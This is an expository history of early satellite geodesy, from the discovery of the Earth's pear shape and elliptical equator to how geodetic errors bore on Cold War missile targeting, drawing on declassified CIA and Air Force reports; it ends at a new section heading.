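In the summer of 1958 Eckels noticed that Vanguard 1 sometimes moved slightly faster than expected and sometimes slightly slower, according to Time's *Earth's Bulges*. Her and her colleagues' evidence was the 80-day swing in the orbit's eccentricity, which they had followed for 240 days, or three full cycles, by the time they published. The magazine's explanation that a satellite's speed reflects the pull of gravity makes it sound as if she had seen the satellite speed up over one region and slow down over another.

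O'Keefe, who had recently moved to NASA from the Army Map Service, announced the result to the American Physical Society. His paper with Eckels and Squires appeared in *Science* on 27 February 1959. They calculated that the third harmonic changes gravity at the Earth's surface by up to 4.7 ± 0.4 milligals, where a milligal is about a millionth of the Earth's gravity. This corresponds to a J3 of −2.4 ± 0.2 millionths. A harmonic of that size raises or lowers the geoid at the poles by 15 metres. A longer paper followed in the *Astronomical Journal* in September, with estimates of J2, J4 and J5 as well.

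The modern value of J3 is −2.53 millionths. Multiplying it by the Earth's radius and by P3, the function of latitude that belongs to it, and reversing the sign, gives the height of the geoid that J3 produces at each latitude:

| Latitude | Height of the geoid due to J3 |
|---|---|
| North Pole | +16 m |
| 51° N | 0 |
| 27° N | −7 m |
| Equator | 0 |
| 27° S | +7 m |
| 51° S | 0 |
| South Pole | −16 m |

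J3 alone therefore makes the two poles differ by 32 metres. J5 and J7 have the same sign as J3 and increase the difference to about 40 metres. On a 30-centimetre globe, the pear shape would raise the North Pole by less than a thousandth of a millimetre.

Popular accounts disagree about which hemisphere has the bulge because, as the table shows, sea level is above the ellipsoid in parts of both. The highest point is at the North Pole, the pear's stem, so some writers put the bulge in the north. Others put it in the south, at the pear's fat end, where sea level is higher than the ellipsoid throughout the tropics and middle latitudes. Time described the raised North Pole, the lowered South Pole and the depressed ring in the north, but left out the raised ring in the south.

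The southern ring also covers much more area than the northern cap. Only 23 per cent of the Northern Hemisphere lies above latitude 51, where J3 raises the geoid, and in the rest of the hemisphere J3 lowers it. On average, J3 puts sea level about 2 metres below the ellipsoid in the north and about 2 metres above it in the south. The preface to NASA's volume attributes the pear shape to slightly more material in the Northern Hemisphere, but J3 alone implies the opposite.

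Cook's 1963 review defines J3 so that it is negative, but its formula for the height of the geoid leaves out the minus sign that this definition requires. A reader who put Cook's J3 into the formula would wrongly find the stem of the pear at the South Pole instead of the North Pole.

Doppler tracking of Transit 1B, a navigation satellite the US Navy launched in April 1960, provided an independent check. It used a different instrument from Minitrack and an orbit inclined at about 51 degrees instead of 34, and other scientists did the analysis. Robert Newton and two colleagues at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory published their work on Transit tracking in *Nature* in 1961. By 1963 Cook had averaged several independent studies to get a J3 of −2.41 ± 0.04 millionths.

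The other odd terms were much less certain. Cook's average for J5 was −0.055 ± 0.08, indistinguishable from zero, and his value for J7 was −0.45 ± 0.09. Estimates of J3 itself could also be badly wrong if the satellite had a less favourable orbit. The Soviet scientist I. D. Zhongolovich got values ranging in size from 1.7 to 10 millionths, depending on which observations he included.

### The elliptical equator

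In 1961, Newton and Imre Izsak of the Smithsonian observatory independently found that the equator is not a circle either. Izsak published first. He used Baker-Nunn photographs of two satellites and simplified the problem by assuming that the camera positions were exact and that only one longitude term mattered.

Newton directly examined how far Transit 4A ran ahead of or behind its predicted position. Tracking from stations around the world showed the error rising and falling every 12 hours, by about a kilometre either way. An elliptical equator would produce this period, because it has two bulges and the Earth's rotation carries both beneath the orbit each day. The timing of the wobble also shifted from day to day as the orbit's node moved, as it should if the cause is fixed to the rotating Earth. The effect of an elliptical equator grows with the square of the sine of the orbit's inclination,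 so Transit 4A, at 66.8 degrees, was about 2.7 times as sensitive to it as Vanguard 1.

The coefficients that Cook collected imply that the longest radius of the equator is about 65 metres greater than the shortest. Present-day models put the difference at about 70 metres, with the long axis passing near 15° W and 165° E. This elliptical shape therefore raises and lowers the geoid at the equator by about 35 metres, roughly twice the effect at the poles of J3, the more famous "pear" term.

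Scientists in 1961 could not be so confident about it. Kaula used camera observations of three satellites, but his data from Vanguard 2 and Vanguard 3 gave an apparently significant value for a term that must be almost exactly zero, because otherwise the Earth would not be spinning about its natural axis. He rejected both satellites and relied on the third. Cook thought Newton's data the most reliable, but pointed out that the assumed positions of the tracking stations depended on the same coefficients Newton was trying to find. In 1963 Cook still saw no trustworthy value for any longitude term.

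Syncom 2, a communications satellite in a different kind of orbit, removed much of the doubt. It stayed near one longitude, so the same part of the equator's ellipse pulled on it day after day and made it drift slowly. According to NASA's volume, this motion substantially confirmed the earlier analyses.

### The dispute over equilibrium

O'Keefe thought these small numbers had large consequences for geophysics. In 1958 the geodesists W. A. Heiskanen and F. A. Vening Meinesz had published a textbook that set out what they called the "basic hypothesis of geodesy", that the Earth's gravity field is very nearly that of a fluid in equilibrium. The reasoning was that rock deep in the Earth yields slowly under pressure, so over millions of years any large excess of mass should sink or spread until it balances.

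A spinning fluid in equilibrium has a circular equator and is symmetrical about it, so it has no J3. The hypothesis allowed some departure from this, and Heiskanen and Vening Meinesz set a limit. They multiplied the average gravity anomaly in a region, in milligals, by its area in millions of square kilometres, and expected the product to stay below about 30. The average anomaly could then reach about 30 milligals in a region 1,000 kilometres square, but only about 3 in one 3,000 kilometres square.

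The pear-shaped term exceeds this limit because it covers such large areas. The average anomaly in each polar cap is only about 2 milligals, but the cap covers some 57 million square kilometres, so the product is 120. The product for each of the two belts between the caps and the equator is more than twice as large.

O'Keefe and his colleagues then asked what could hold up such an excess. It amounts to a load of about 20 atmospheres on the Earth's surface, which Time compared to the weight of 200 feet of extra rock over an area the size of the Atlantic. Using an argument from the British geophysicist Harold Jeffreys, they calculated that the interior must bear stresses of roughly the same size all the way down to the core, or about four times as large if only the top 700 kilometres carried them. They suggested that either the mantle, the thick layer of rock beneath the crust, might be stronger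 than most geophysicists assumed, or slow convection currents in it might be holding the surface out of shape. The second explanation contradicted Vening Meinesz's hypothesis about equilibrium but agreed with his long-standing argument that such currents existed.

J2 supplied a second argument, which took longer to work out. How much a spinning fluid body flattens depends on how its mass is arranged. In the late nineteenth century Rodolphe Radau showed that the effect of this arrangement depends almost entirely on one number, the moment of inertia about the axis, C. It measures how hard it is to change the body's spin and is larger when more of the mass lies far from the axis.

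Before 1958 geophysicists could not directly measure C, the Earth's moment of inertia about its polar axis. But they knew the precession of the Earth's axis, the slow turning that the Moon and Sun cause by pulling on the equatorial bulge. Precession gives the ratio (C − A)/C, where A is the moment of inertia about a line through the equator. O'Keefe explains in his lectures that they then assumed the real flattening was the same as that of a fluid Earth. This gave them enough equations to solve for all the unknowns, and they got a flattening of about 1/297.3. That agreed well with the surveyors' value of 1/297, which seemed to support both results.

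Satellites made the assumption unnecessary. J2 is equal to (C − A)/Ma², with M for the Earth's mass and a for its equatorial radius, so dividing J2 by the precession ratio leaves C alone:

C/Ma² = 0.0010828 / 0.0032724 = 0.3309

A fluid Earth with this moment of inertia would have a flattening of 1/299.7, according to Cook. The measured flattening was 1/298.2. So the Earth bulges less than geodesists had believed, but about 100 metres more than a fluid Earth would.

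Some geophysicists accepted the excess and explained it by the Earth's history. Walter Munk and Gordon MacDonald suggested in 1960 that the bulge was left over from a time when the Earth spun faster. Tides slow the Earth's rotation, and if the interior is stiff enough, the Earth's shape will lag behind. By their figures, the present bulge matches the rate of spin 10 million years ago. Cook revised this to 3 million years, but his calculation appears to rest on an excess in J2 of 4.3 millionths. This does not fit his own flattening figures, because a fluid flattening of 1/299.7 implies an excess of about 11 millionths.

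More seriously, the relic bulge cannot account for the pear shape or the elliptical equator, because faster spin would have left the Earth symmetrical about its axis and its equator. Munk and MacDonald also compared the satellite harmonics with the pattern of continents and oceans and found no relation. Cook got the same result with newer data. The uneven masses therefore had to lie deeper, in the mantle.

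Modern researchers favour moving rock in the mantle as the explanation. Ricard, Chambat and Lithgow-Bertelloni built a model of density differences in the mantle that explains much of the geoid. It agrees with images from earthquake waves and broadly with models of convection. They expected that modelling the Earth's rigid outer layer in more detail would improve the fit. In *Flattening of the Earth*, Chambat, Ricard and Valette (2010) also attribute the extra bulge most probably to density differences in the mantle. They recalculated its size after finding that a widely used formula from 1982 lacked a factor of 6. With this correction and a better value for the moment of inertia, the difference between the equatorial and polar radii is 113 ± 1 metres larger than it would be in a fluid Earth, compared with an earlier estimate of 98 metres.

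O'Keefe was therefore right that the Earth exceeds the limit Heiskanen and Vening Meinesz set. The hypothesis that the Earth is shaped like a spinning fluid is still approximately true, because such a fluid would have about 99.5 per cent of the Earth's difference between equatorial and polar radii.

### The 1959 values and today's

The table compares the values published in 1959 with present ones. The harmonics are in millionths, and the flattenings follow from J2.

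| Quantity | Sputnik 2, Vanguard 1 and Explorer 4 | Vanguard 1 alone | Present value |
|---|---|---|---|
| J2 | 1,083.0 ± 0.2 | 1,082.5 ± 0.1 | 1,082.63 |
| Flattening | 1/298.21 | 1/298.27 | 1/298.26 |
| J3 | – | −2.4 ± 0.2 | −2.53 |
| J4 | −1.3 ± 0.2 | −1.7 ± 0.1 | −1.62 |
| J6 | −0.1 ± 1.5 | – | +0.54 |

By the end of 1959, anyone with access to a scientific library could find the difference between the equatorial and polar radii to within about 4 metres. The solution from Vanguard 1 alone was wrong by little more than 1 metre. J2 has since become known far more precisely, and Chambat and colleagues put its uncertainty at about 0.0005 millionths, but these improvements have moved the surface of the ellipsoid very little.

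Progress on the smaller terms was less steady. In 1963 Cook preferred the seven-satellite solution by King-Hele and two colleagues, but its J4 was about −0.8, only half the modern value and clearly worse than the one O'Keefe's group had obtained from a single satellite four years earlier. The odd terms kept analysts busy for decades. King-Hele, Brookes and Cook (1980), in *Odd Zonal Harmonics in the Geopotential, from Analysis of 28 Satellite Orbits*, returned to them more than twenty years after Eckels noticed the first one. (Their co-author is G. E. Cook, not the A. H. Cook who wrote the 1963 review.)

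The International Astronomical Union officially accepted the new flattening sooner. At its Hamburg meeting in August 1964, it adopted a value of 1/298.25 as part of the century's first major revision of the astronomical constants.

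## How geodetic errors become misses at the target

Data from early satellites corrected the estimated difference between the Earth's equatorial and polar radii by 91 metres, but the old error had not necessarily made missiles miss by the same distance. Planners use the flattening in more than one part of the targeting calculation. Depending on the part, a small error can grow on the way to the target or hardly matter.

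Six months before Sputnik, the CIA's secret report *A Summary of Estimated Soviet Capabilities in Geodesy, Gravimetry, and Cartography* (1957) assessed how well the Soviet Union could aim missiles at Europe and North America. It distinguished errors in the relative position of launch site and target from the effect of gravity anomalies on a missile in flight. Gravity anomalies are departures from the gravity that a smooth ellipsoid would produce. The direction of "down" at the launch site also affects accuracy, but in a different way.

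### Position, gravity and the vertical

An error in position shifts the impact point by about the same distance. If a planner's coordinates put a factory 300 metres east of where it stands, a perfect missile will land 300 metres east of the factory. An error in the launch site's coordinates has much the same effect. Only the target's position relative to the launch site matters, so if the coordinates of both are 300 metres too far east, the errors cancel.

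That is why surveyors could tolerate conflicting datums for so long. The CIA's analysts noted that neighbouring countries' coordinates for the same border points sometimes differed by hundreds of metres, and even by several kilometres. Linking surveys across oceans was harder still. The CIA's *Basic Elements of the Geodetic Problem*, an undated annex to a secret paper, gives the uncertainty of the Hiran radio link between Europe and North America as 240 feet (73 metres) either way. Star sights taken at sea were accurate to no better than a mile.

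Gravity errors build up during the flight, because nothing corrects the warhead's course once the engines stop. If the real pull differs from the guidance computer's gravity model by a constant amount a, then after a time t the warhead is out of place by roughly

displacement = ½ a t²

An intercontinental flight lasts about half an hour, or 1,800 seconds, according to Matthew Bunn and Kosta Tsipis's "The Uncertainties of a Preemptive Nuclear Attack" (*Scientific American*, 1983). An error of one milligal in the gravity model would move the warhead 16 metres in that time if it acted in the same direction throughout. The effects usually cancel in part, because the warhead passes over some regions where gravity is stronger than in the model and others where it is weaker. The warhead also spends most of the flight hundreds of kilometres up, where mainly the broad features of the gravity field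 affect its path, as they do a satellite's. In 1957 the CIA thought that unknown gravity anomalies could cause a larger miss than errors in position.

A missile aligned with an uncorrected plumb line steers by a tilted frame of reference while its engines are burning. As a rough guide to the effect, turning a missile's heading by one second of arc moves the impact point 31 metres sideways at a range of 10,000 kilometres, and less at shorter ranges. The effect of a tilt also depends on its direction. A sideways lean pushes the missile off to one side. A forward or backward lean slightly changes the angle of climb, which may change the range very little, just as a ball thrown at 45 degrees lands in almost the same place as one thrown at 46. Plumb-line deflections of several seconds of arc are common, so neglecting them could move the impact point by a hundred metres or more.

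The CIA's analysts called deflections at launch points the greatest current need, ahead of gravity anomalies along the flight path. This need was also the easiest to meet without outside help, because a government can survey the gravity around its own launch sites in secret and in as much detail as it likes.

### The rule in the *Air Intelligence Digest*

Geodetic errors made little difference to the missiles of 1957. The same analysts estimated that errors in the missile itself were at least ten times as large, and that a destructive radius of four or five miles made geodesy even less important. They still gave reasons to worry about it: missiles would improve, commanders might want to destroy some things and spare others, and some targets would be worth hitting but too numerous to justify a large warhead for each. Surveys also take years, so a government that waited until it needed the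 data would get them late.

Two years later the Air Force explained the arithmetic to its own officers, in the March 1959 *Air Intelligence Digest* article that the CIA later released. To combine the two kinds of error, it squares them, adds the squares and takes the square root:

total error = √(missile CEP² + geodetic error²)

For a missile with a CEP of 5,000 feet and a geodetic error of 5,000 feet, this comes to 7,071 feet, which the *Digest* rounds to 7,000 and considers not bad if the target is a large area. It then supposes that engineers cut the CEP to 1,000 feet, which it calls "a tremendous achievement". This removes four-fifths of the missile's own error but reduces the expected miss by little more than a quarter, to 5,099 feet.

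A geodetic error below 30 per cent of the CEP adds less than 5 per cent to the total error. For the missile with a 5,000-foot CEP, a geodetic error of 1,000 feet adds 100 feet, but one of 7,000 feet adds 3,600.

The Air Force expected its missiles to improve so much by 1962 that geodetic errors of more than 1,000 feet would seriously degrade their performance. But according to the article, the error for about a fifth of the potential targets in the Soviet bloc, including many important ones, ran up to "an unknown quantity".

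### Why more warheads do not average it out

Squaring and adding is the right way to combine independent random errors, such as those made by two people who each measure half of a wall. But a geodetic error repeats from shot to shot. If the map puts a target 5,000 feet too far north, every missile fired at that target is aimed 5,000 feet too far north. The CIA's *Probable United States and USSR Geodetic Accuracies Between ICBM Launch Sites* (1957) calls the missile's own errors random and the geodetic ones systematic.

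The *Digest*'s total is a fair guide to the typical miss over a long list of targets whose errors differ in size and direction, but it can badly mislead a planner deciding how many missiles to fire at one target. Suppose the shots scatter in the usual bell-shaped pattern and the target is small compared with the CEP. A geodetic error of k times the CEP then multiplies each shot's chance of hitting by 2 to the power −k². If the total from the *Digest*'s rule were the CEP of a wider, correctly centred scatter, the chance would instead be multiplied by 1/(1 + k²).

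| Geodetic error compared with the CEP | Chance of a hit if the error were scatter | Chance of a hit with a fixed offset |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 times | 92% | 94% |
| Equal | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Twice | 1/5 | 1/16 |
| Five times | 1/26 | about 1 in 33 million |

(The chances are fractions of what the same missile would have with no geodetic error.)

The second row shows the *Digest*'s first example, with both errors at 5,000 feet, where the two methods happen to agree. The last row shows its improved missile. No number of shots with that missile would be enough, because they would all land in a tight group nearly a mile from the target. Using the rule, one would wrongly conclude that 26 times as many shots would be enough.

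Extra missiles can make up for a geodetic error only if their scatter is wide enough for some to reach the misplaced target, and even then the average point of impact doesn't move. According to the CIA's *Requirement for Geodetic Accuracy*, a memo from February 1958, the Air Force would have to launch additional missiles to have an acceptable chance of damage if the relative position of launch site and target was uncertain by more than a certain distance, which the CIA removed before releasing the memo. The memo is about the first generation of missiles, whose scatter was wide enough for this to work. An offset equal to the CEP takes twice as many missiles to restore the odds, and an offset of twice the CEP takes sixteen times as many.

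Bunn and Tsipis compare the two kinds of error to dice. If each of 2,000 warheads has its own random error, the attack is like 2,000 rolls, and the overall result is predictable. If a group of warheads has one error in common, that group is like a single roll. A mistake of 20 metres in the position of one silo, the underground concrete shaft that protects a missile, probably applies to its neighbours too, since the same survey located them all. Missiles fired from neighbouring silos also fly through almost the same gravity field, so they share a gravity error.

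When the CEP is measured from the average point of impact rather than the target, it doesn't include an offset common to all the impacts. A country can therefore report excellent accuracy for a missile that would consistently miss.

Bunn and Tsipis argued that Americans had exaggerated the danger to their own silos, and the possibility of large shared errors helped their case. They gave no measurement of these errors, but said that an attacker could not have measured them either and would have had to gamble.

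### Silos and cities

A half-megaton warhead has to explode within about 300 metres of a Minuteman silo to destroy it, by Bunn and Tsipis's figures. If a geodetic error puts the aim point 450 metres off, the silo will survive even if the missile flies perfectly. It will also survive a second perfect shot at the same aim point.

If the target is a city, the same error barely changes the total damage. Ten seconds after such an explosion, the shock wave has travelled about five kilometres and can still wreck ordinary houses. Moving the centre by 450 metres spares some streets on one edge and destroys others on the opposite edge.

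So the value of good geodesy depended on what a government intended to attack. The geodesy of 1957 was good enough for a force meant only to threaten cities, but not for one meant to destroy the other side's missiles before launch once they were in silos. The CIA had remarked in November 1957 that each country's launch areas would be prime targets for the other, and that some sites would be "hard", meaning underground. The *Digest* used the same case, an attack on a hardened missile base, to illustrate its rule.

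Bunn and Tsipis calculated that a shared error of less than about 100 metres makes almost no difference against silos of this strength, because the warhead's destructive radius covers it.

### Finding out where test missiles fell

Calculating a CEP requires measuring where test missiles land, and early ones usually fell in the open ocean. The missile historian David Stumpf traces the methods for locating them in a special journal issue from the Air Force Historical Foundation (2025). Radar could show roughly where a missile would come down, but not accurately enough to judge its guidance, so engineers used sound to locate the impact.

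At a depth of about 4,000 feet in the Atlantic, sound travels more slowly than in the water above or below. Sound waves leaving this layer bend back into it, so the noise of a small explosion can carry for thousands of miles. Some test vehicles released a small bomb that exploded underwater, and microphones at three or more shore stations recorded when the sound arrived. The differences in arrival time gave the explosion's position. The method was first used to find lost aircrews, and in 1948 a rescue network could locate an explosion between California and Hawaii to within about 3 nautical miles. That was accurate enough for a search party, but the uncertainty was as large as the errors the missile engineers wanted to measure.

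For better results they laid microphones on the sea floor around the target, five in a pentagon and one in the middle, which picked up the splash directly. Stumpf gives this arrangement an accuracy of 30 feet, although his figure for tests of the Polaris submarine missile in two of these target areas is closer to 300 feet. On 9 September 1959 one such array, off Wake Island, recorded the impact of the first Atlas intercontinental missile launched from California. At Eniwetok, a Pacific atoll, observers with surveying instruments and cameras watched the lagoon from towers and could locate an impact to within about 100 feet. Later a radar there scanned for the splash, and engineers tested it by dropping sand-filled oil drums from an aircraft.

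By the late 1960s the Navy needed to track many warheads from one missile, so it dropped floating microphones from aircraft. The microphones found their own positions using sea-floor transponders, which the Navy had surveyed with its Transit navigation satellites. Satellite geodesy was now used to measure missile accuracy as well as to improve it.

All these methods measure how a missile performs on a test range, so they mostly miss geodetic error. The testers have surveyed the target area, so a test cannot reveal errors in the coordinates of a foreign silo. It also cannot reveal gravity errors along a route the missile did not fly. Bunn and Tsipis point out that most Soviet tests covered 6,500 kilometres, while many wartime flights would have covered nearly 10,000 kilometres over quite different terrain. Engineers needed geodesists to determine the gravity field, although they could find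 a gyroscope fault by flying more tests.

### A rough value for the satellite corrections

The following is a back-of-envelope estimate, not a published or official figure, of how far a missile would have missed if its planners had kept the old gravity values.

The satellites lowered J2 from about 1,092 to 1,082.6 millionths, a change of 9.4 millionths. A change in J2 alters the vertical pull most over the poles, by three times the change multiplied by surface gravity:

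3 × 9.8 × 0.0000094 = 0.00028 metres per second squared, or 28 milligals

The factor for J3 is four instead of three. Planners before 1959 had no J3 at all, so the whole 2.5 millionths is a correction:

4 × 9.8 × 0.0000025 = 0.0001 metres per second squared, or 10 milligals

(This is about double the 4.7 milligals that O'Keefe's group published because theirs is the change at sea level, and sea level itself stands higher where the pull is stronger.)

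If these errors acted at full strength for 1,800 seconds, ½ a t² gives a miss of about 450 metres for the flattening and 160 metres for the pear-shaped term. Both figures could easily be wrong by a factor of two. The warhead spends little time over the pole and flies at a height where both terms are weaker, which reduces the miss. But much of the error is vertical, and a warhead descending at a shallow angle turns an error in height into a larger one along the ground. For a route across the Arctic, fair estimates are some hundreds of metres for the flattening and about 150 metres for the pear-shaped term.

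The larger figure applies only to a planner who had been using the old Western flattening of 1/297. The flattening of Krasovsky's ellipsoid was already so close to the satellite value that a Soviet planner who based the gravity formula on it would have gained perhaps 15 metres of accuracy from the new J2. The pear-shaped term was new to both sides.

Early missiles missed by far more than any of these distances. On 21 March 1959 the Air Force test-fired a Thor, an intermediate-range missile, over 1,302 nautical miles. It landed 2.86 nautical miles (5.3 kilometres) short, according to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Missile Firing Results* (1959). In a December 1957 estimate, the CIA expected the first Soviet intercontinental missile to have a CEP of 5 nautical miles or less at its full range of about 5,500 nautical miles. The State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate*, written somewhat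 later, gave Soviet inertial guidance a theoretical CEP of about 3 nautical miles and predicted about 5 in real operations. It said the CEP could fall to 2 nautical miles by 1963 and to 1 between 1965 and 1970, but stressed that these forecasts were very uncertain. By 1983, according to Bunn and Tsipis, the Soviet SS-19 had a CEP of about 250 metres and the best Minuteman III about 185.

The table applies the *Digest*'s rule to these missiles, as if each had flown with the uncorrected gravity values.

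| Missile | CEP | Added by the old flattening (450 m) | Added by leaving out J3 (160 m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Soviet ICBM, 1957 estimate | 9,300 m | 11 m | 1 m |
| Soviet ICBM, forecast for 1963 | 3,700 m | 27 m | 3 m |
| Soviet ICBM, forecast for 1965–70 | 1,850 m | 54 m | 7 m |
| SS-19, 1983 | 250 m | 265 m | 47 m |
| Minuteman III, 1983 | 185 m | 302 m | 60 m |

Accounting for J3, which O'Keefe's group published in February 1959, would have reduced the expected miss by about a metre for the kind of missile the Soviet Union was then thought to have. Correcting the flattening would have reduced it by perhaps ten metres. For a missile of 1983, the old flattening would have more than doubled the expected miss, and the effect would have been worse than the table suggests because the error would have been a shared offset larger than the CEP. No missile of 1983 flew with the old values.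 Bunn and Tsipis put the remaining errors in gravity and in target position at several tens of metres each, much smaller than the errors from guidance and re-entry.

### The CIA's estimates of Soviet geodesy

In an April 1957 report, the CIA estimated the geodetic error in Soviet missile targeting. For the case most favourable to the Soviet Union, it assumed that Soviet surveyors had connected their network to Alaska's across the Bering Strait. Missiles with a range of 5,000 miles could then reach the whole United States from sites a few hundred miles inland, with the launch site and target both located on the North American datum. The CIA put the geodetic error in that case at 300 to 500 feet (90 to 150 metres). Under less favourable conditions, it doubted that the Soviet Union could do better than 1,000 feet.

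These estimates were largely inference, because the CIA had no postwar Soviet survey catalogues to check. It assumed that the Soviet network was accurate to one part in 100,000 over long distances, because the published Soviet specifications resembled Western ones. Over 5,000 miles, that is an error of about 260 feet, not counting any error in the link across the strait.

The analysts had good reasons to take Soviet geodesy seriously. The Soviet Union had about 6,000 trained engineers and 10,000 technicians in the field, and its first-order network, the most accurate grade of triangulation, covered two-thirds of its territory. When Soviet geodesists moved the network onto Krasovsky's ellipsoid in the 1940s, some points in Siberia shifted by 3,000 feet, which shows how large the errors in even a respectable national survey could be. The CIA also noticed a Soviet drive for precision, "verging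 on the obsessive", that went far beyond what map-makers or engineers needed, but in April it would not yet claim that missiles were the reason.

By October the CIA was less cautious. In *Soviet Capabilities in Geodesy Through 1967* (1957), dated two weeks after the launch of Sputnik, its analysts believed that the missile programme had greatly stimulated Soviet geodesy. They also expected Soviet scientists to use satellites to measure the Earth's size and shape. They thought this would take a nearly circular orbit, preferably several thousand miles up, and accurate tracking from stations all over the world, which the Soviet Union did not have. Work on Sputnik 2 and Vanguard 1, both in markedly elliptical orbits, soon showed that the analysts had been too pessimistic about these requirements.

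The United States was testing ways to measure distances across oceans using eclipses and photographs of the Moon, and Soviet teams were observing eclipses too. In one of the April estimates, the CIA thought that if the West freely released its complete results, the Soviet Union could probably reduce its error to about 500 feet by 1965 for any launch site in the country.

The *Digest*'s rule gives an idea of how much that would have improved accuracy. For a missile with a CEP of 5 nautical miles, halving the geodetic error from 1,000 to 500 feet reduces the total error by 12 feet. With a CEP of 1 nautical mile, the American forecast for the late 1960s, the reduction is about 60 feet.

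### Published maps and secret ones

Almost every country outside the Soviet bloc sold or gave away large-scale maps and published catalogues of surveyed points, so a Soviet planner could look up the coordinates of an American city, dam or airfield. The CIA judged that open Western publication contributed significantly to Soviet missile accuracy. The Soviet Union, by contrast, kept its own postwar maps and catalogues secret, along with the results of its resurvey of eastern Europe.

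Access to gravity data was just as lopsided. In 1932 the Soviet Union began a survey to take at least one reading for every 1,000 square kilometres of the country, and by 1947 it had taken 15,000. Soviet law also required oil and mineral prospectors to make their readings usable in the national network, which by one authority's count added hundreds of thousands more. Soviet scientists collected foreign readings too, and their catalogue of these had over 25,000 entries by 1951. The most recent Soviet catalogue the Americans had was an unofficial one from 1935 with 6,000 points, mostly from uncoordinated surveys.

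When Americans asked why a release of Arctic data left out gravity, Soviet officials replied that gravity data were strategic and that the US Air Force was known to be interested in them. For the International Geophysical Year, the Soviets offered two stations to record how the pull of the Moon and Sun slightly flexes the Earth each day, but the CIA considered these measurements militarily worthless. According to the CIA's October report, some Soviet scientists wanted to exchange gravity data with the West but had no say.

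The West also withheld some data. At a 1956 planning meeting for the Geophysical Year, Soviet delegates pointed out that the United States had not published the gravity readings it took from submarines, and argued that it could hardly accuse others of secrecy. American oil companies also kept most of their readings private for commercial reasons. These omissions were small compared with withholding an entire country's maps.

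The imbalance affected what each side would have asked for in a joint project. The CIA believed that Soviet geodesists wanted a survey link across the Bering Strait and might propose a joint effort with the Americans by about 1960. It advised that the Soviet Union would gain more from the link unless it handed over accurate survey data for several hundred miles on its own side. Without that data, the link would have tied Soviet launch sites to North America, whose maps were already on sale, while connecting American planners to a survey network they had no access to.

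American planners turned to overhead photographs. According to the February 1958 memo, the Air Force had obtained the positions of a number of points, and the Smithsonian Astrophysical Observatory, among others, had determined that they could be placed on a common world datum. If a reconnaissance photograph showed both a target and one of these points, an analyst could measure from one to the other. If no photograph showed both, the target's position could be worked out from a strip of overlapping photographs with a known point at each end. The Air Force wanted strips that ran between certain cities and passed over its targets. A document from the National Reconnaissance Office, the agency that ran American spy satellites, mentions several hundred known points inside the Soviet Union, many of them recognisable from the air. It gives the accuracy of reference points in general as 500 to 1,000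 feet.

The published satellite results could not supply those positions. J2 and J3 describe the gravity field of the whole planet, so anyone could use them to calculate a flight path, but not to locate a particular silo. A Soviet planner with Western maps already had the coordinates of most targets, so a better model of the gravity field supplied part of the information that was still missing. An American planner in 1959 was often less certain of the target's position than of the gravity field.

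## What military coordinate systems took from satellites

From 1958 geodesists published better figures for the Earth's shape, which missile planners needed, and over the next 25 years American missiles became far more accurate. The published results contributed to this improvement only if they reduced geodetic error, the missile forces adopted them, and the adopted values came from open papers rather than classified work.

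The US Defense Department issued versions of the World Geodetic System (WGS), its single coordinate system for the whole Earth, in 1960, 1966, 1972 and 1984. Missiles were a main reason for building it. According to a US Army training text, *The World Geodetic System*, the Air Force was actively involved because it had intercontinental missiles, and it spent some 20 years collecting the data.

### WGS 60 and its one number from a satellite

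The builders of WGS 60 joined the continents mostly without satellites, by comparing two independent descriptions of the geoid. The astrogeodetic description came from star observations, which gave the deflection of the vertical at many survey points. Adding up these small slopes gave the geoid's height relative to the local datum's ellipsoid. The gravimetric description came from gravity readings and Stokes's formula, which gives the geoid's height relative to an ellipsoid centred on the Earth's mass. Because the geoid is the same in both cases, any mismatch between the two sets of heights shows how far the local ellipsoid is from its proper place.

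The Army and the Air Force did this separately. The Air Force averaged the mismatches at selected stations, while the Army shifted each datum to minimize the overall mismatch. Their results for the North American, European and Tokyo datums agreed so well that the Defense Department merged them, according to the Defense Mapping Agency's *Geodesy for the Layman*. The department also used the Hiran radio survey across the North Atlantic and a similar Canadian survey.

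The method required gravity readings from everywhere. Air Force contractors, many of them at civilian universities, flew gravimeters between several thousand base stations around the world so that readings from different surveys could share one scale. This also made oil prospectors' data usable. Where nobody had taken a reading, analysts estimated one from the local topography and what they knew of the Earth's crust.

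The Defense Mapping Agency states that satellites contributed only one number to WGS 60, a value for the Earth's flattening that came from the drift of a satellite's node. Vetter writes that WGS 60 contained no satellite data at all, but he was listing the data behind gravity models, so he may have left out the flattening, which is a constant of the ellipsoid. The agency is probably right, because it was describing its own department's system and gave more detail.

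The flattening was 1/298.3, which matches the rounded results of the published analyses of Sputnik 2 and Vanguard 1. Krasovsky had chosen the same value for Soviet maps in 1940. The agency does not name the satellite or the analyst behind the figure. The published papers are the most likely source, but the figure could also have reached the Pentagon through John O'Keefe, who had worked at the Army Map Service before he joined NASA and analysed Vanguard 1.

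The Army Map Service also had its own estimate of the flattening. Irene Fischer, a mathematician who had fled Vienna to escape the Nazis, joined the service about five years before Sputnik, and calculating the flattening was one of her first projects, according to Invention & Technology's *Irene K. Fischer, Geodesist*. Colleagues dismissed her result because it differed from the figure that the International Association of Geodesy had long accepted, and she could not get permission to publish it. Satellite data later confirmed it. The article relies heavily on Fischer's memoirs and does not give her value, so it is hard to judge how close she came. If the account is right, the Army had a better value before any satellite flew but did not trust it, and the satellite papers mattered more for confirming that value than for supplying it.

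Fischer later played a central part in the World Geodetic System. NASA used her ellipsoid for its Mercury flights, and colleagues called it the Fischer Ellipsoid, although she preferred "Mercury Datum". She spent seven years revising it as satellite data accumulated.

Missile engineers had to account for the Earth's bulge, represented by the term J2. Vetter estimates that a trajectory calculated without J2 would be wrong by 2 kilometres at a range of 2,000 kilometres and by 20 kilometres at about 6,000. Satellite measurements changed the value of J2 by a little under one per cent, which would have shifted the calculated trajectory by about 17 metres at the shorter range and 170 at the longer one. That fits the earlier rough estimate of some hundreds of metres for an intercontinental shot. Vetter adds that in the late 1950s and early 1960s, engineers calculating flights shorter than the Earth's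 radius generally used J2 and ignored every other term, including the pear-shaped one.

### Two ways to join continents by satellite

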